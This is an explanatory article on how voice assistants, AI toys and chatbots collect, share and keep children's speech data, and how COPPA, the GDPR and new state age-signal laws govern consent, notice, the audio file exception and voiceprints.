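# Children's data privacy in voice assistants, talking toys and chatbots: the rules on collection, consent and retention

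## What does a talking toy or voice assistant record, and who receives it?

To hold a spoken conversation with a child, smart speakers, talking toys and chatbot apps record the child's voice and turn the recording into text. They send the recording, the text or both over the internet to the company that sells the product, and often to other companies that help run it. Privacy law governs what those companies may collect, when a parent must agree, and how long they may keep the data. In the United States, the main law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. In the European Union, it is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the United Kingdom has kept in amended form.

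A conversational agent is software that answers a person in spoken or written language. Some companies build one into a plush animal, doll or robot. Such a toy is an AI toy if it holds open-ended conversations by sending the child's speech to a generative model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that composes a new reply to whatever it receives. Other companies offer the public a general-purpose assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or ChatGPT, which children also use.

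### From Hello Barbie to AI toys

Mattel's 2015 doll Hello Barbie could already talk with a child over the internet. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes how it worked. The child held down the doll's belt buckle to record, and the doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to a server. Software there compared the child's words with thousands of prewritten lines, and the doll spoke the closest match. It could bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier. Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

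Smart speakers reached far more homes. Amazon sold a children's edition of its Echo Dot speaker, and more than 800,000 children used Alexa through their own profiles, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA. These assistants mostly carried out commands, such as playing a song or answering a factual question.

Toy makers then began using generative models. One forerunner was Moxie, a $1,500 robot whose maker, Embodied, used OpenAI's technology to analyse what children told it and to reply, GZERO Media reported. By late 2025 China alone had more than 1,500 AI toy companies, according to Murray and colleagues. OpenAI and Mattel announced a partnership that year. Mattel then delayed its AI toy plans, and the campaign group Fairplay urged it to make the delay permanent, The National (2025) reported. Amazon went ahead with a generative Alexa and new devices for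 children, according to Magid's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* (2025). The American toy company Curio has eight AI plush toys in its 2026 range. US PIRG Education Fund tested four AI toys for its 2025 report and seven for the next one, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

### One sentence, from microphone to log

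Suppose a seven-year-old girl tells her internet-connected toy bear her name and the name of her school, then asks it why the sky is blue. The bear is imaginary, but each detail in what follows comes from a real product.

A talking toy needs a trigger to start recording. With Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, the child holds down a button in its paw while speaking. Murray and colleagues consider this "push-to-talk" design the safest because the child controls when the toy records.

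Other toys keep the microphone on all the time while software on the device listens for a set phrase, called a wake word. According to Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), Miko 3, a small robot on wheels, starts recording when it hears "Hey, Miko" and continues for ten seconds after the speaker stops. The recording therefore includes anything family members nearby say in those ten seconds. Wake-word software also sometimes starts recording by mistake. Amazon calls this a "false wake" in its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, and the audio is saved in the account's history with the other recordings.

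Curio's toys use a third design, in which a shake or a press of the power button starts a "listening mode" and the toy answers whenever someone stops talking. It stays in that mode until the child tells it to shut off, holds the button down, or leaves it inactive for ten minutes. Curio describes this as listening only when the user has intentionally turned the toy on. Murray and colleagues, whose Curio rocket joined in a nearby conversation, call it always-on listening. Both descriptions fit, because the child decides when the session starts, but the microphone then picks up everyone in the room.

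The microphone now produces a recording, the stored audio of what the girl said. Curio encrypts this audio and sends it over Wi-Fi to its own servers. Technical details go with it, including an internet address, which gives a rough location, and a device identifier, a number that stays the same between sessions and so identifies this particular bear. Miko collects both. Bondu's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers a plush toy from a San Francisco company, adds the precise location of the parent's phone, which the company uses to pair the toy and connect it to Wi-Fi. A toy company may have this information before any software has worked out what the girl said.

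Speech recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript, and the company that runs it is often not the one that sells the product. Bondu sends the audio to an outside service, which transcribes it in real time. Murray and colleagues thought Curio's recordings probably also go to an outside service before they are deleted. Curio, Miko and Bondu all promise to delete the audio once they have the transcript. Amazon, by contrast, keeps recordings from its children's service on Alexa so that parents can listen to them, and to improve the child's experience and its own products.

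Deleting the audio protects the girl's voice, which a fraudster can clone from a few seconds of recording. But her name and school remain in the transcript, which anyone with access can search.

A company can also use the recording to create a voiceprint, a numerical template that can be used to recognise the speaker. The bear would need one to tell the girl from her brother, but not to explain the sky. Miko tells parents that it will "store and recognize your child's unique face and voice data" to personalise the robot. The company says in its retention schedule that the training for wake words and faces happens entirely on the robot and that the data never reach its servers. Storage location matters because a thief who breaks into a company's server can take thousands of templates, while one who steals a robot gets only one household's.

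The transcript becomes part of a prompt, the full text that the toy company's software sends to the generative model. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study in which young children designed and tested AI toys, describes how one such system produces a reply. One service stores each toy's settings and the instructions for its behaviour. Another loads the context of the conversation, retrieves any relevant material, calls the language model and saves the answer. Commercial toys can also add facts about the child to the prompt. Murray and colleagues found that Curio's app lets a parent enter a child's age and interests and write a custom instruction, and Bondu accepts the names of relatives and pets and the shows the child likes.

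The model provider is the company whose model produces the toy's answers. Kumma came set to OpenAI's GPT-4o when Murray and colleagues tested it. OpenAI told them that no one under 13 may use its models, but that it lets other companies build children's toys on them if those companies keep minors safe. Parents would learn little from OpenAI's consumer privacy policy about what it does with the bear's conversations. OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2026), like the general policy whose text it shares, excludes content that the company processes for its business customers. Parents do not normally see the contract between OpenAI and the toy company that governs this content. Curio tells customers that it has "custom no-data-sharing agreements" with its vendors.

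A safety filter checks the girl's question, the draft answer, or both. The toy company may use its own filter or another company's. Murray and colleagues report that OpenAI supplies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for breaches of its rules. They also cite a Google case study suggesting that Miko uses Google's Gemini model for part of this work. Filtering reduces privacy because a company's software has to read the conversation, and Miko lists content moderation among its reasons for keeping transcripts. In US PIRG Education Fund's latest tests, the filters in two toys weakened as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice.

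Speech software then turns the approved text into audio, which travels back over Wi-Fi, and the bear tells the girl that air scatters blue light more than red.

The companies keep a log of what the child said, what the toy answered, when, and on which device. Curio shows parents the full transcripts in an app and deletes them after 90 days. Murray and colleagues took the storage to be for the parents' benefit, but Curio gives its purpose as "quality improvement and safety verification". Miko gives parents summaries of activity but no transcripts. It does save transcripts, which it says are "without Personal Data". For that to be true when a child mentions her name and school, software would have to find and remove both. Amazon's Parent Dashboard covers calls, skills and smart-home controls, but parents who want to check particular voice interactions need to use the Alexa app or its privacy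 settings.

A company also holds information the child never gave it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, lists analysis of emotional tone, records of what makes a child engage or lose interest, and conclusions about the child's interests and development. From one question about the sky, the bear's software might record an interest in science and a cheerful mood. The reviewers found such conclusions unreliable, but even a wrong one in a child's profile is data about that child. A child who asks about dinosaurs every day may love dinosaurs, or may only have discovered that the toy answers questions about them well.

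### What generative models change

Much of this process is a decade old, since Hello Barbie also recorded, uploaded and remembered what children said. The biggest change is that children now have reason to tell a toy more. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of how children make sense of AI toys, contrasts the "constrained, task-specific" AI of the earlier dolls with the flexible dialogue of toys built on large language models. A scripted doll runs out of lines, but a generative toy can follow a child from the sky to her teacher to a quarrel at lunch, asking another question each time. Murray and colleagues expect such toys to draw out more personal information than other smart toys do, above all when the toy presents itself as a friend and the child does not realise a company is behind it.

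A toy that recalls earlier conversations also has to store information from them. Curio advertises toys that learn from their conversations with a child and adjust to her, and Common Sense Media counts recall of earlier conversations among the features that build attachment. For a toy bear to greet a girl by name next week and ask about her school, some company or device has to keep both facts until then.

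Curio's privacy policy in 2025 listed four other companies that might collect or hold a child's information: Kids Web Services, Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services, OpenAI and Perplexity AI. A general-purpose assistant can involve fewer companies. If the girl put her question to ChatGPT on her mother's phone, OpenAI would both sell the service and provide the model. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* also allows it to monitor what people submit and estimate a user's age.

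The newest models may let a toy answer a child without first transcribing her speech. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime* presents a single model that takes in audio and produces audio, replacing separate programs for recognising speech, composing a reply and speaking it. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) announced a stronger version for developers, GPT-Realtime-2. Curio, Miko and Bondu all describe products that turn speech into text first. If a toy used an audio model directly, the model provider would receive the child's voice itself, with her accent and mood audible in it. A promise to delete recordings "after transcription" would also become unclear, since the toy could answer her without anyone making a transcript.

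### The two laws in outline

COPPA protects children under 13 by giving rights to their parents. It applies to operators, the companies that run online services and are responsible for the data they collect, such as the company that sells the girl's bear. An operator is covered if its service is directed to children, or if its service is for a general audience and it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rule and enforces it, and the Department of Justice can sue on its behalf, as it did over Alexa. The FTC's account of the Alexa case summarizes an operator's main duties. An operator must give notice and obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects a child's personal information, using a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. It must delete the information when a parent asks,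 and keep it only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it.

The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person of any age. Its main duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, but a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, also has duties. The bear's maker would usually be a controller, and a speech-recognition firm that only follows the maker's instructions would be a processor. Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of six. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) explains that for children the regulation adds Article 8, on parental consent, and Recital 38, which recognises that children may understand less about the risks and their rights. Each country has a supervisory authority that enforces the law and hears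 complaints, and Miko tells its customers in Europe that they may complain to one.

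## When does COPPA cover a voice service that a child uses?

Whether COPPA protects a child's question to a voice device depends less on the child's age than on the device. A talking bear is directed to children, so the company that sells it needs parental consent. The maker of a smart speaker intended for a general audience may have no obligations to the child's parents under COPPA unless it has actual knowledge that the child is under 13.

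The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) contains the current tests, and companies have had to comply with most of its amendments since 22 April 2026. Under these tests, a service may be mainly for children, child-directed but with an older main audience (a "mixed audience" service), or for the general public.

### Services made for children

The FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by considering its subject matter, visuals, characters, activities, music and language, the people who appear in it, and its advertising. No single factor is decisive. The agency also weighs evidence of who the operator wanted to reach and who actually uses the service. In 2025 it added four examples of this evidence: marketing plans and materials, what the operator tells customers or other companies, reviews, and the ages of people who use similar services.

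Companies objected to the last two. They argued that a competitor could plant false reviews and that no operator has access to a rival's user data. The FTC kept both examples but conceded that they may carry little weight in some cases. It does not expect operators to monitor them continuously, and it gives much more weight to marketing, which operators control.

COPPA clearly covers the bear, because it is a plush animal with a friendly voice and its maker advertises it to parents of young children. The company must therefore treat everyone who talks to it as a child, even adults. Asking users their age or reserving the toy for adults in its terms would not release the company from this duty.

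Whether COPPA covers the model provider is less clear. The toy company is strictly liable when another company collects a child's personal information through its toy. The other company is liable only if it collects the information "directly" from users and has actual knowledge that the service is child-directed. In 2024, the FTC proposed deleting "directly" to cover companies that knowingly receive children's data second-hand. Most commenters who addressed the proposal opposed it, and the FTC dropped it, partly because a company with no relationship to the family would struggle to notify a parent and obtain consent.

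That decision matters for AI toys because a child's words often go to the toy company's servers before they reach the model provider, so the provider could argue that it collects nothing directly from the child. But the FTC also described a second way for a company to become liable. In online advertising, companies often attach a flag to data to show that it concerns a child. A company that receives the flag has actual knowledge that this user is a child, even if it did not collect the data directly from the child-directed service. A prompt instructing a model to answer "a seven-year-old girl" conveys the same fact, though the FTC was writing about advertising and did not discuss prompts.

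### Services for a mixed audience

A family quiz game played through a speaker might appeal strongly to children even if its main audience is adults. The FTC would first apply the factors above to decide whether the game is child-directed. If it is, the FTC would use the same factors to decide whether children are the primary audience. Unless they are, the operator may screen users by age and apply COPPA's protections only to those who identify themselves as under 13.

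The operator must screen for age before collecting personal information, except for the limited purposes for which the rule waives parental consent. The screening must also be neutral, so the operator can't preset the form to an adult age or hint that older players get more features. The timing requirement is difficult for a game with no screen, because a recording of a child's voice is itself personal information under COPPA, even if the child is only stating their age. The operator could ask for the age in a companion app instead, or try to fit the spoken answer within one of the rule's exceptions to parental consent, which the FTC confirmed are available to mixed-audience services.

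Some commenters wanted operators to verify the ages users give. The FTC declined to require this because it lacked evidence about the benefits and burdens. A seven-year-old who claims to be 14 will therefore pass a properly designed age screen, and the operator may treat her as 14.

### Speakers and chatbots made for everyone

A general-audience service, such as a smart speaker that plays songs and answers questions about the sky, does not become child-directed merely because its content suits children. But if part of the service is directed to children, the operator must treat all visitors to that part as children, unless children are not that part's primary audience and the operator screens for age.

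A speaker with a child profile probably meets both of COPPA's tests. The children's mode, with its own stories and games, looks like a child-directed portion of a larger service. A parent who creates the profile usually tells the company that the user is a child, so the company has actual knowledge.

If the girl has no profile, the company has only her mother's account and no record that a child lives in the house. The FTC says operators of general-audience services have no duty to investigate their users' ages, so COPPA does not apply until the company has actual knowledge that a child is using the service. COPPA may apply while she uses a storytelling skill made for small children, because that skill is a child-directed service in its own right. When she closes it and asks the assistant about the sky, she is using the general-audience service again.

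A family therefore gets COPPA's protection on a shared speaker largely by telling the company about the child. Parents who never open the settings are the least likely to have that protection, and they may also know the least about what the speaker records.

The fourth case is a general-purpose chatbot whose terms bar anyone under 13. The ban is evidence of the company's intended audience, since the FTC considers what operators tell the public. But the agency could weigh it against advertising that features young children or data showing that many of them use the product. The FTC considered a more predictable test, which would have exempted a service if the operator's own analysis found that children made up less than a set percentage of users. Most commenters on the idea opposed it. Some feared that companies would manipulate the figures, and others that they would collect more data about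 everyone to produce them. The FTC abandoned the proposal. A percentage test could also have exempted very large services with many child users, since 1% of 100 million users is a million children.

A chatbot that helps adults with work, travel and cooking is most likely a general-audience service, so its duties under COPPA depend on whether the company has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. Once the company knows that a user is seven, it has to obtain parental consent or stop collecting the child's data, even if its terms ban children from using the service.

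### What gives a company actual knowledge?

The FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement of 25 February 2026 gives the example of a general-audience operator that has actual knowledge that a user is a child because its age-verification tool identifies the user as 11. The statement defines age verification to include checks that confirm an age, tools that estimate an age or age range, and tools that infer a likely age from "various signals". A prediction based on how someone writes or speaks can therefore give a company actual knowledge, even if nobody has seen a birth date.

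Prediction software seldom gives a single age, though. It may report a 70% chance that the user is under 13, or an age range of 11 to 15. The FTC has not said what probability amounts to knowledge, or how to treat a range that includes ages on both sides of 13. Suppose a chatbot company switches on its protections for children only when its software estimates at least a 90% chance that the user is under 13. The policy statement leaves open whether the company "knows" that a user is a child when the estimate is 85%. The answer could affect many children, because a company that wants to misclassify few older users will set a high threshold and miss more children.

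A child may tell a voice service her age, for example by saying "I'm seven." Ordinary age screens also rely on users stating their age, and the FTC notes that operators can gain actual knowledge that a user is a child without an age-verification tool. The closest FTC staff guidance concerns services where people post messages. Under that guidance, an operator may have actual knowledge if it monitors the posts, if a responsible employee sees a child state her age, or if someone such as a parent alerts the company.

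Usually no employee sees a message sent to a chatbot. Software transcribes it, a filter may scan it, and a model composes a reply. A company could reasonably argue that this processing does not give it knowledge that the user is a child, because people joke, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of their children, and speech recognition makes mistakes. That argument is fairly strong when the words sit unread in a log. It is much weaker when the chatbot simplifies its answer for a seven-year-old or saves "user is seven" for later conversations, because the company's product is then using the information that the company claims not to have. The FTC has not decided this question.

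A childish voice alone is the weakest evidence that a company knows a user is a child. Some adults have high voices, and a company that has no duty to investigate ages doesn't have to analyse pitch. The case is different if the company runs software that separates children's speech from adults', perhaps because a recogniser trained on children makes fewer errors with them. Its system then labels the speaker a "child". That label resembles the output of an age-inference tool, but the FTC's definition covers tools "used to obtain information about a user's age", and the company could argue that it used the software only to improve transcription.

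### Collecting data to check a user's age

These rules gave companies a reason not to check users' ages, because checking can create actual knowledge that a user is a child, which triggers all of COPPA's duties. The check may also break the rule, because estimating age from a face or voice means collecting personal information from a possible child before a parent has agreed. One industry commenter asked for an exception that would let operators collect photographs for this purpose, and in 2025 the FTC replied that it had neither proposed nor intended one. It added that information from someone other than the child, such as a reliable outside platform, does not count as collected from a child.

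The February 2026 policy statement removed much of the second risk. The FTC approved it by two votes to none. Under it, the agency will not take enforcement action under the COPPA rule against operators of general-audience and mixed-audience services for collecting, using or disclosing personal information to determine a user's age without parental consent. The FTC set six conditions. The operator must:

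- use the information only to determine age;
- disclose it only to companies that it has taken reasonable steps to vet, with written assurances that they will protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly;
- keep it no longer than the age check requires, then delete it promptly;
- explain clearly in its privacy policy what it collects for this purpose;
- protect it with reasonable security;
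- take reasonable steps to determine that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

The operator must also comply with the rest of the COPPA rule.

A speaker company could use this policy to estimate age from a short voice sample, but it would have difficulty using the girl's ordinary questions. If it records "why is the sky blue?" to answer her and also analyses the recording to estimate her age, the policy covers only one of those two purposes. A separate sample that the company deletes after the check would fit the conditions better.

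The policy does not help the bear's maker, which must treat every user as a child anyway. It is only the FTC's promise about how it will use its discretion, so it does not bind state attorneys general, who can also bring COPPA cases. The FTC can withdraw the policy, and has said that it intends to review the COPPA rule to address age verification.

Companies that sell age checks welcomed the change. Julie Dawson of Yoti, one such company, wrote that 2026 might be the year the "actual knowledge" paradox "begins to unwind" if the FTC put its position into the rule, according to the IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*. The policy makes checking ages less risky, but operators still have no general duty to check, and they still take on all of COPPA's duties if they learn that a user is a child.

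### Age signals from phones and app stores

Several states are taking that choice away from app developers by requiring an app store or operating system to tell them a user's age group. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which was amended by a September 2026 act (text in CalMatters, 2026), applies from 1 January 2027. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system must ask for the age or birth date of the device's main user. It then sends apps a signal placing that person in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. A developer must request the signal when a user downloads and launches its app.

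The California act treats a developer that receives a signal as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. That knowledge extends to the developer's website if the user logs in there from the same device. If the girl has her own tablet and her parents entered her age correctly, a chatbot company that receives the signal can no longer treat her as a user of unknown age.

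California cannot decide what "actual knowledge" means in a federal statute. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) advises developers to analyse whether an under-13 signal also triggers COPPA. It probably does, because the FTC already treats a flag marking a user as a child as actual knowledge in the advertising industry, and a signal from the operating system conveys the same information in a more standard form. California also requires developers to use the signal to comply with applicable law, although Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* observed that the original act does not specify how they should respond.

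The signal describes the device's main user, who may not be the person speaking. If the girl borrows her mother's phone, the chatbot company receives "18 or over". Developers must normally rely on the signal, but they must disregard it when they have "clear and convincing information" that the user's age is different. The act's examples concern ages that an account holder supplies, so a child profile the mother created in the app would override the adult signal from her phone. The examples are not exhaustive, so one could argue that a child saying "I'm seven" should count too.

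Four other states make app stores responsible for determining users' ages. Developers must get the user's age category from the store and, if the user is a minor, a parent's consent. Texas and Utah require the store to verify the age by a commercially reasonable method, according to Kelley Drye, while California accepts what the account holder enters. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* and Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy* (2026) give the dates for these four laws.

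| State | Source of the age signal | Status in late 2026 | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | App store | In force during an appeal | State attorney general enforces |
| Alabama | App store | Starts 1 January 2027 | Covers new and existing accounts |
| California | Operating system | Starts 1 January 2027 | Penalties of up to $7,500 per affected child; older devices have until 1 July 2027 |
| Utah | App store | Starts 6 May 2027 | Covers new and existing accounts; private lawsuits only |
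| Louisiana | App store | Starts 1 July 2027 | State attorney general enforces |

A district court blocked the Texas law days before its start date of 1 January 2026. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, lifted the block temporarily in May, and in a published order of 4 June it allowed the law to stay in force during the appeal (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to intervene in July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The appeals court heard arguments in August on whether the law is valid, and the outcome depends on how the law defines app stores, according to Sellers (2026) in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*.

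These laws will affect chatbots more than speakers or toys. When a child has her own phone or tablet, each app she downloads will receive a signal of her age. A shared speaker has no single main user, and California's act covers computers, mobile devices and other "general-purpose" machines, which probably excludes speakers and almost certainly excludes talking toys. The app that controls the speaker runs on a parent's phone, so the signal it receives will give the parent's age.

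### Teenagers and schools

COPPA's protection ends on a child's thirteenth birthday. If a 13-year-old tells a chatbot her name, her school and about a quarrel with her best friend, COPPA does not require the company to notify her parents or get anyone's consent. The FTC can still act against unfair or deceptive practices that affect users of any age, such as breaking a promise to delete recordings, but that power does not give teenagers or their parents COPPA's rights to consent, review and deletion.

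Both houses of Congress have voted to narrow this gap, but in different ways. The Senate passed a bill known as COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent in March 2026 (Senator Markey's office, *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Senate Passage*, 2026). It would extend the law to teenagers aged 13 to 16 and let them consent for themselves (The Washington Times, 2026). The House passed its own version by 267 votes to 117 as part of a larger package, the KIDS Act (Tech Policy Press, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The House version would define a child as anyone under 14 and create a separate category for teenagers aged 14 to 17 (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*). A 13-year-old could therefore consent for herself under the Senate's bill but would count as a child under the House's, and only the House's would extend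 protection to 17-year-olds.

The House package also includes a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on harms to minors online. A Senate committee approved the Senate's version on 5 August, but the two houses still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

Use in schools raises the question of who can consent on a parent's behalf. If a teacher brings the talking bear into a classroom of seven-year-olds, COPPA covers it just as it does at home, but the company may want one agreement with the school instead of 25 with families. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding an exception for this to the rule, along with definitions of a school and of a school-authorised educational purpose. It left these provisions out in 2025 to avoid a conflict with changes the Department of Education was planning to its own regulations on student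 records.

The agency said it would continue to apply its existing guidance, which lets a school consent in the parents' place if the company uses the children's information only for the school's educational purposes. With the school's consent, the bear's maker could therefore record and answer the children's questions in class, but that consent would not allow it to build advertising profiles of the children or sell their conversations.

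## When must a parent consent to a recording under COPPA?

COPPA treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information, so the maker of a talking toy must notify a parent and get consent before a child asks the toy a first question, unless the audio file exception applies. That exception lets an operator answer a child's spoken request without consent if it deletes the recording immediately afterward. It suits a simple voice search much better than a toy that holds conversations.

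### What the operator must tell the parent

The FTC added recordings to COPPA's list of personal information in 2013, citing their "very personal nature". The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding the Applicability of the COPPA Rule* (2017) explains that an operator has collected a recording as soon as it gathers the file, so the rule applies even if the operator deletes the file quickly.

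The IP address and device number sent with the recording are also personal information. So is anything a child says about herself or her parents, once the operator combines it with one of those identifiers. In 1999 the FTC gave a child's hobbies and toys as examples. If a girl tells her toy bear "I love dinosaurs", her statement becomes personal information when the company stores it with the bear's device number.

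The operator must first send the parent a direct notice stating what it wants to collect, how it will use the information, which third parties would receive it and why. This notice may identify the third parties by name or by category. The FTC (2025) allowed this choice because parents may learn more from a category than from the name of a company that sells only to other businesses. The longer notice on the operator's website or app must give both names and categories.

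Even with a parent's consent, an operator may not make a child give more information than an activity reasonably requires as a condition of taking part. An operator would probably break this rule if its toy bear worked only after the girl named her school.

The consent also covers only that parent's own child. According to a legal commentary on the 2017 statement, published by JD Supra, a parent who sets up a connected toy cannot consent for the other children it records during a play date. None of the rule's exceptions specifically covers visitors, so a toy that answers whoever is in the room will sometimes record children whose parents have not consented.

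### How a parent can consent

The rule lists nine acceptable methods. Any operator may use these seven:

- a signed form that the parent returns by post, fax or scan;
- a transaction with a credit card, debit card or online payment system that alerts the account holder;
- a call to trained staff on a free telephone number;
- a video call with trained staff;
- a government identity document that the operator checks against a database;
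- multiple-choice questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer;
- a photo identity document that software compares with a picture of the parent's face, after which a trained person confirms the match.

An operator that uses identity documents or face pictures must delete them promptly after the check.

Until 2025, the card method required an actual charge. The FTC removed that requirement because it expected more parents to use a card if they did not have to pay. PRIVO, which runs an FTC-approved compliance programme, opposed the change. It argued that children under 13 increasingly have debit cards, and that a transaction without a charge gives the parent too little information. It also reported that parents choose the card method up to 11% of the time when they know the charge will be refunded. The FTC replied that PRIVO had cited no data on children under 13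 having debit cards, and that operators could still charge parents and refund them.

The other two methods, "email plus" and "text plus", are easier for parents, but only operators that do not disclose children's information may use them. Under text plus, which the FTC added in 2025, the operator texts the parent, and the parent replies with consent. The operator must then confirm the consent, for example by a later text, a letter or a telephone call, and tell the parent that they can withdraw it.

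One industry group wanted a single reply to count as consent. The FTC refused because a child could give the operator her own number or reply from a parent's phone. The extra step gives the parent another chance to notice, but the FTC still considered impersonation more likely by text or email than by the other methods. Operators that disclose children's data can't get consent by text or email, so if a child does pose as a parent, only one company holds information that no parent agreed to share.

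Text plus would suit the bear's maker, because the mother probably sets up the toy through an app on her phone. But the company may use this method only if sending the girl's words to a model provider doesn't count as disclosure.

### The audio file exception

After the FTC added recordings to the rule, companies asked whether they needed consent for audio that they converted to text and deleted almost instantly. In 2017 the agency announced that it would not take enforcement action over such recordings. It reasoned that voice commands help children who cannot yet write and people with disabilities, and that a recording deleted at once is unlikely to help anyone contact a child. In 2025 it made this policy a legal exception by adding it to the rule as § 312.5(c)(9).

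An operator needs neither consent nor a direct notice if it:

- collects an audio file containing the child's voice "and no other personal information";
- uses the file to respond to the child's specific request;
- uses it for nothing else;
- does not disclose it;
- deletes it immediately after responding.

The operator must still explain in its online notice why it uses the recordings and that it deletes them, but it does not have to describe the technology. Parents have to find this notice for themselves, so a family could use the product for years without learning that it records.

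A child who tells a television remote "show me cartoons about whales" is making the kind of request the FTC had in mind for its exception to parental consent. A child who only asks a talking bear why the sky is blue is also making a specific request. But almost every condition of the exception is hard to meet in a conversation with a generative toy.

#### Identifiers, names and schools

The recording exception requires that the operator collect "no other personal information", which is a problem even if the girl never says her name. An internet-connected bear has to send an IP address with the recording, and the FTC lists IP addresses as personal information. A separate exception lets an operator collect such identifiers without consent to run its service, but it also applies only if the operator collects "no other personal information". If both exceptions are read literally, a device that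 sends a voice recording and an IP address together qualifies for neither.

The FTC can hardly have intended this, since it would leave the audio file exception with almost nothing to cover. It is more sensible to read the rule as letting an operator combine the two exceptions if it meets the other conditions of each. This is an inference from the exceptions' purpose, because the FTC did not discuss the point when it adopted the audio file exception.

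If a talking bear asks a girl her name, the operator needs a parent's consent. The exception in the FTC's 2017 policy statement does not apply when an operator asks by voice for information that would otherwise count as personal, and the statement lists a name as an example.

The example is a harder case because the girl volunteers her name and school. The 2017 limit concerned information that an operator requests. The 2025 text has no such qualification, and the rule defines collection as gathering information from a child "by any means". A first and last name is personal information by itself, and a first name or a school becomes personal information when the company combines it with an identifier. If the bear's maker saves the girl's sentence under the bear's device number, it has probably gone beyond the exception, even though it never asked for her name or school.

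The company could answer that it collected only a recording, and that the name was just part of the sound. This argument is reasonable if its software deletes the recording and every trace of the name once the bear has replied. The rule's provision on removing information from children's postings does not cover a private talk with a bear, because it applies only to information that a child could make public. Under that provision, an operator that removes personal information from a child's postings before they become public, and from its own records, has not collected that information. The FTC described the provision in 2017 as a way to deal with accidental collection, such as when a child types personal details into an open text box.

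The commentary on JD Supra suggested having the toy recognise and transcribe only certain key terms. That could work for a doll with prewritten lines, but a generative model needs most of the sentence to compose a sensible reply. The maker could strip out names before saving the transcript, but its software would first have to recognise them.

#### Who is asking whom?

A "specific request" suggests that the child wants something in particular, but a generative toy often leads the conversation. If a toy bear asks a girl what she did at school and she describes a quarrel at lunch, she is answering the company's question rather than making a request. The FTC's examples, a search and a spoken instruction, give the bear's maker little support for arguing that she requested a conversation when she pressed the button.

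Accidental recordings fit even less well, because a speaker that wakes by mistake may record a child who has not asked it for anything.

The ban on other uses is easier to apply. The 2017 statement rules out profiling, targeted advertising and using the voice to identify the speaker, even in the moment before the recording is deleted. It is less clear about using recordings to improve the service. *FTC's New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children's Voices*, a 2017 guide for developers from the law firm Fenwick, warned that the FTC might treat machine learning on the recordings as more than a replacement for written words. The 2025 text strengthens that warning, since improving a speech recogniser for future customers is a different purpose from answering the child who is speaking. A company such as Amazon, which keeps children's recordings partly to improve its products, cannot rely on the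 exception for those recordings.

#### Follow-up questions and transcripts

Suppose the girl next asks, "So why is it red at bedtime?" The model needs her earlier question to link "it" to the sky. If the company keeps that question as text, it can delete each recording as soon as the bear answers. If it uses a model that works directly on audio, it may need to keep the first recording to answer the second question. It would then be keeping a recording after responding to the request, which the rule's text forbids. The company could call the whole conversation one request, but that reading would let it keep every recording until the girl stopped talking, even if she talked for an hour.

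The exception lets an operator collect an audio file and requires it to delete that file, but does not mention transcripts, so whether the operator may keep the text depends on whether the text is personal information. A stored question such as "why is the sky blue?", with no identifier attached, reveals nothing about any particular child, but a log filed under the girl's bear that includes her name, her school and her quarrel clearly does.

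A company that deletes the audio therefore still needs consent for the log. A toy that shows parents transcripts in an app, as Curio's does, has to connect each conversation to a family's account, and so does a toy that remembers a child's interests from one week to the next. The makers of such toys should expect to need consent for the conversations they save.

The exception is also limited to audio. kidSAFE, another FTC-approved compliance programme, asked the agency to extend it to pictures, so that an app could turn a child's photograph into a cartoon and then delete the original. The FTC declined because it did not have enough evidence to justify a wider exception. A toy maker therefore needs a parent's consent to collect a picture of a child's face even where it might not need consent to collect a recording of her voice.

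### Voiceprints and other data taken from a voice

A company can delete a recording but keep a voiceprint made from it. Since 2025, COPPA has listed voiceprints separately as personal information, so the maker of a talking bear needs a parent's consent to create one, even if only to tell siblings apart.

The FTC had proposed a broader definition of a biometric identifier in 2024, which included "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data". Supporters of strong protection argued that a child can't change her voice the way she can change a password, so stolen biometric data could identify her for life. They also feared that criminals would use the data to imitate children. A coalition of state attorneys general wanted the definition to include recordings from which someone could extract a voiceprint, and any data generated from them. Some consumer groups wanted it to cover everything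 derived from biometric data.

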